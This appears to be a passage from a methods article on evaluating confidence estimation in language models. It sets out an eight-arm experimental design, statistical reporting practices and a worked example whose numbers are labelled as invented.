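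The question alone can also help predict whether a model will answer correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) made this prediction for Llama 3 8B with a tiny text encoder given only the question, and its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. On ParaRel, one of the two datasets behind most of EliCal's average lead, a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.888 on subject areas included in training and 0.703 on new ones. A much simpler score, based on the probabilities of the first token when the model must answer in one word, had AUROCs of 0.692 and 0.731. The simpler score was therefore better than the probe on new subjects, which a test limited to familiar ones would not have shown.

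A comparison should include a question-only classifier and a length baseline, so that readers can see how much of the gain is possible without sampling or access to the model. *Pinocchio* (2026) includes length alone, rescaled stated confidence, and the two combined. Recognizing hard questions is still useful as long as users keep asking the same kinds of questions.

### Eight arms

A developer can separate the effects of training, sampling and labels by testing all eight combinations of three choices: original or trained weights, stated confidence or agreement over N samples, and raw or rescaled scores. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) combines two of these choices, testing original, steered and fine-tuned models with raw scores and with four kinds of rescaling.

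| Arm | Weights | Confidence | Scale | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Stated | Raw | The starting point |
| 2 | Original | Stated | Rescaled | What labels add by correcting the scale |
| 3 | Original | Agreement | Raw | What sampling adds without labels |
| 4 | Original | Agreement | Rescaled | Sampling and labels without training, the baseline to beat |
| 5 | Trained | Stated | Raw | The result that papers usually report |
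| 6 | Trained | Stated | Rescaled | Against arm 2, what training adds beyond a better scale |
| 7 | Trained | Agreement | Raw | Against arm 3, whether training makes agreement more informative |
| 8 | Trained | Agreement | Rescaled | Against arms 4 and 6, whether training and sampling add to each other |

Every arm that uses labels gets the same ones. With 1,000 labels, the trained model might use 800 for training and the other 200 to fit its rescaling curve, because its confidence on questions it has trained on is not typical of its confidence on new ones. The original model can use all 1,000 for tuning and rescaling. If the developer can read hidden states, a probe trained on the original model with the same labels is a valuable ninth arm.

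### Measuring the arms

The first test compares confidence alone. All arms rate the same answers, such as the original model's temperature-zero answers, and agreement is the share of samples that match the given answer. The developer then repeats the test with the trained model's answers, since each model may rate its own answers higher. Some trained models can state confidence only at the end of their own reasoning, so they can't rate answers supplied to them. For these models, ACE's distribution-aligned view can at least show whether a difference in accuracy might explain the gap.

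The second test compares complete systems, each generating its own answers with the same inference budget. If the sampling system generates ten answers, the trained system is allowed to use as many tokens for voting or longer reasoning. This can change the ranking, as the budget-matched results showed.

Both tests should report AUROC, Brier score, ECE and the error rate at fixed coverage, with ties broken at random. The second should also report accuracy. Training several times with different random seeds shows whether one run was lucky. To estimate confidence intervals, the developer can resample the questions many times, keeping all the arms' results for a question together. With 500 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.04, so detecting many published gaps would require more questions. The report should give results for each dataset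 separately, because a single dataset can produce most of an average gain. At least one dataset should be unlike the training data.

The developer should also decide before the experiment which arms to compare, which measure to use, and how large a gain would justify training. With eight arms, four measures and several datasets, at least one comparison will almost always favour training by chance.

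### An invented example

Suppose a developer tests the eight arms on 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity we assume the rescaling curves are perfect.

| Arm | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Error at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original, stated, raw | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.347 | 38% |
| 2. Original, stated, rescaled | 0.54 | 0 | 0.238 | 38% |
| 3. Original, agreement, raw | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.229 | 20% |
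| 4. Original, agreement, rescaled | 0.74 | 0 | 0.193 | 20% |
| 5. Trained, stated, raw | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.200 | 22% |
| 6. Trained, stated, rescaled | 0.72 | 0 | 0.198 | 22% |
| 7. Trained, agreement, raw | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.205 | 14% |
| 8. Trained, agreement, rescaled | 0.80 | 0 | 0.166 | 14% |

A paper that reported only stated confidence (arms 1 and 5) would show ECE falling from 0.33 to 0.04 and AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.72. If it also reported raw agreement (arm 3), training would still be ahead on ECE and Brier score. But when agreement is given the same labels as training (arm 4), it does slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence on AUROC, Brier score and error.

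Suppose the developer had required training to lower the error at 50% coverage by at least three points compared with arm 4, with the 95% interval for the reduction entirely above zero. The trained model's stated confidence fails this test because its error is two points higher than arm 4's. Agreement among the trained model's samples passes, lowering the error by six points with an interval of roughly one to eleven. Training is therefore worthwhile here for a developer who will keep sampling.

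A developer who wants to stop sampling needs a different rule, such as accepting a loss of up to three points. The observed loss is two points, but its interval runs from a gain of three to a loss of seven, so 1,000 answers are too few to tell whether the true loss is within that limit. The developer also needs to test the complete systems before making either choice. If the trained model's own answers were right only 52% of the time instead of 60%, the lower accuracy could cancel the gain from better confidence.
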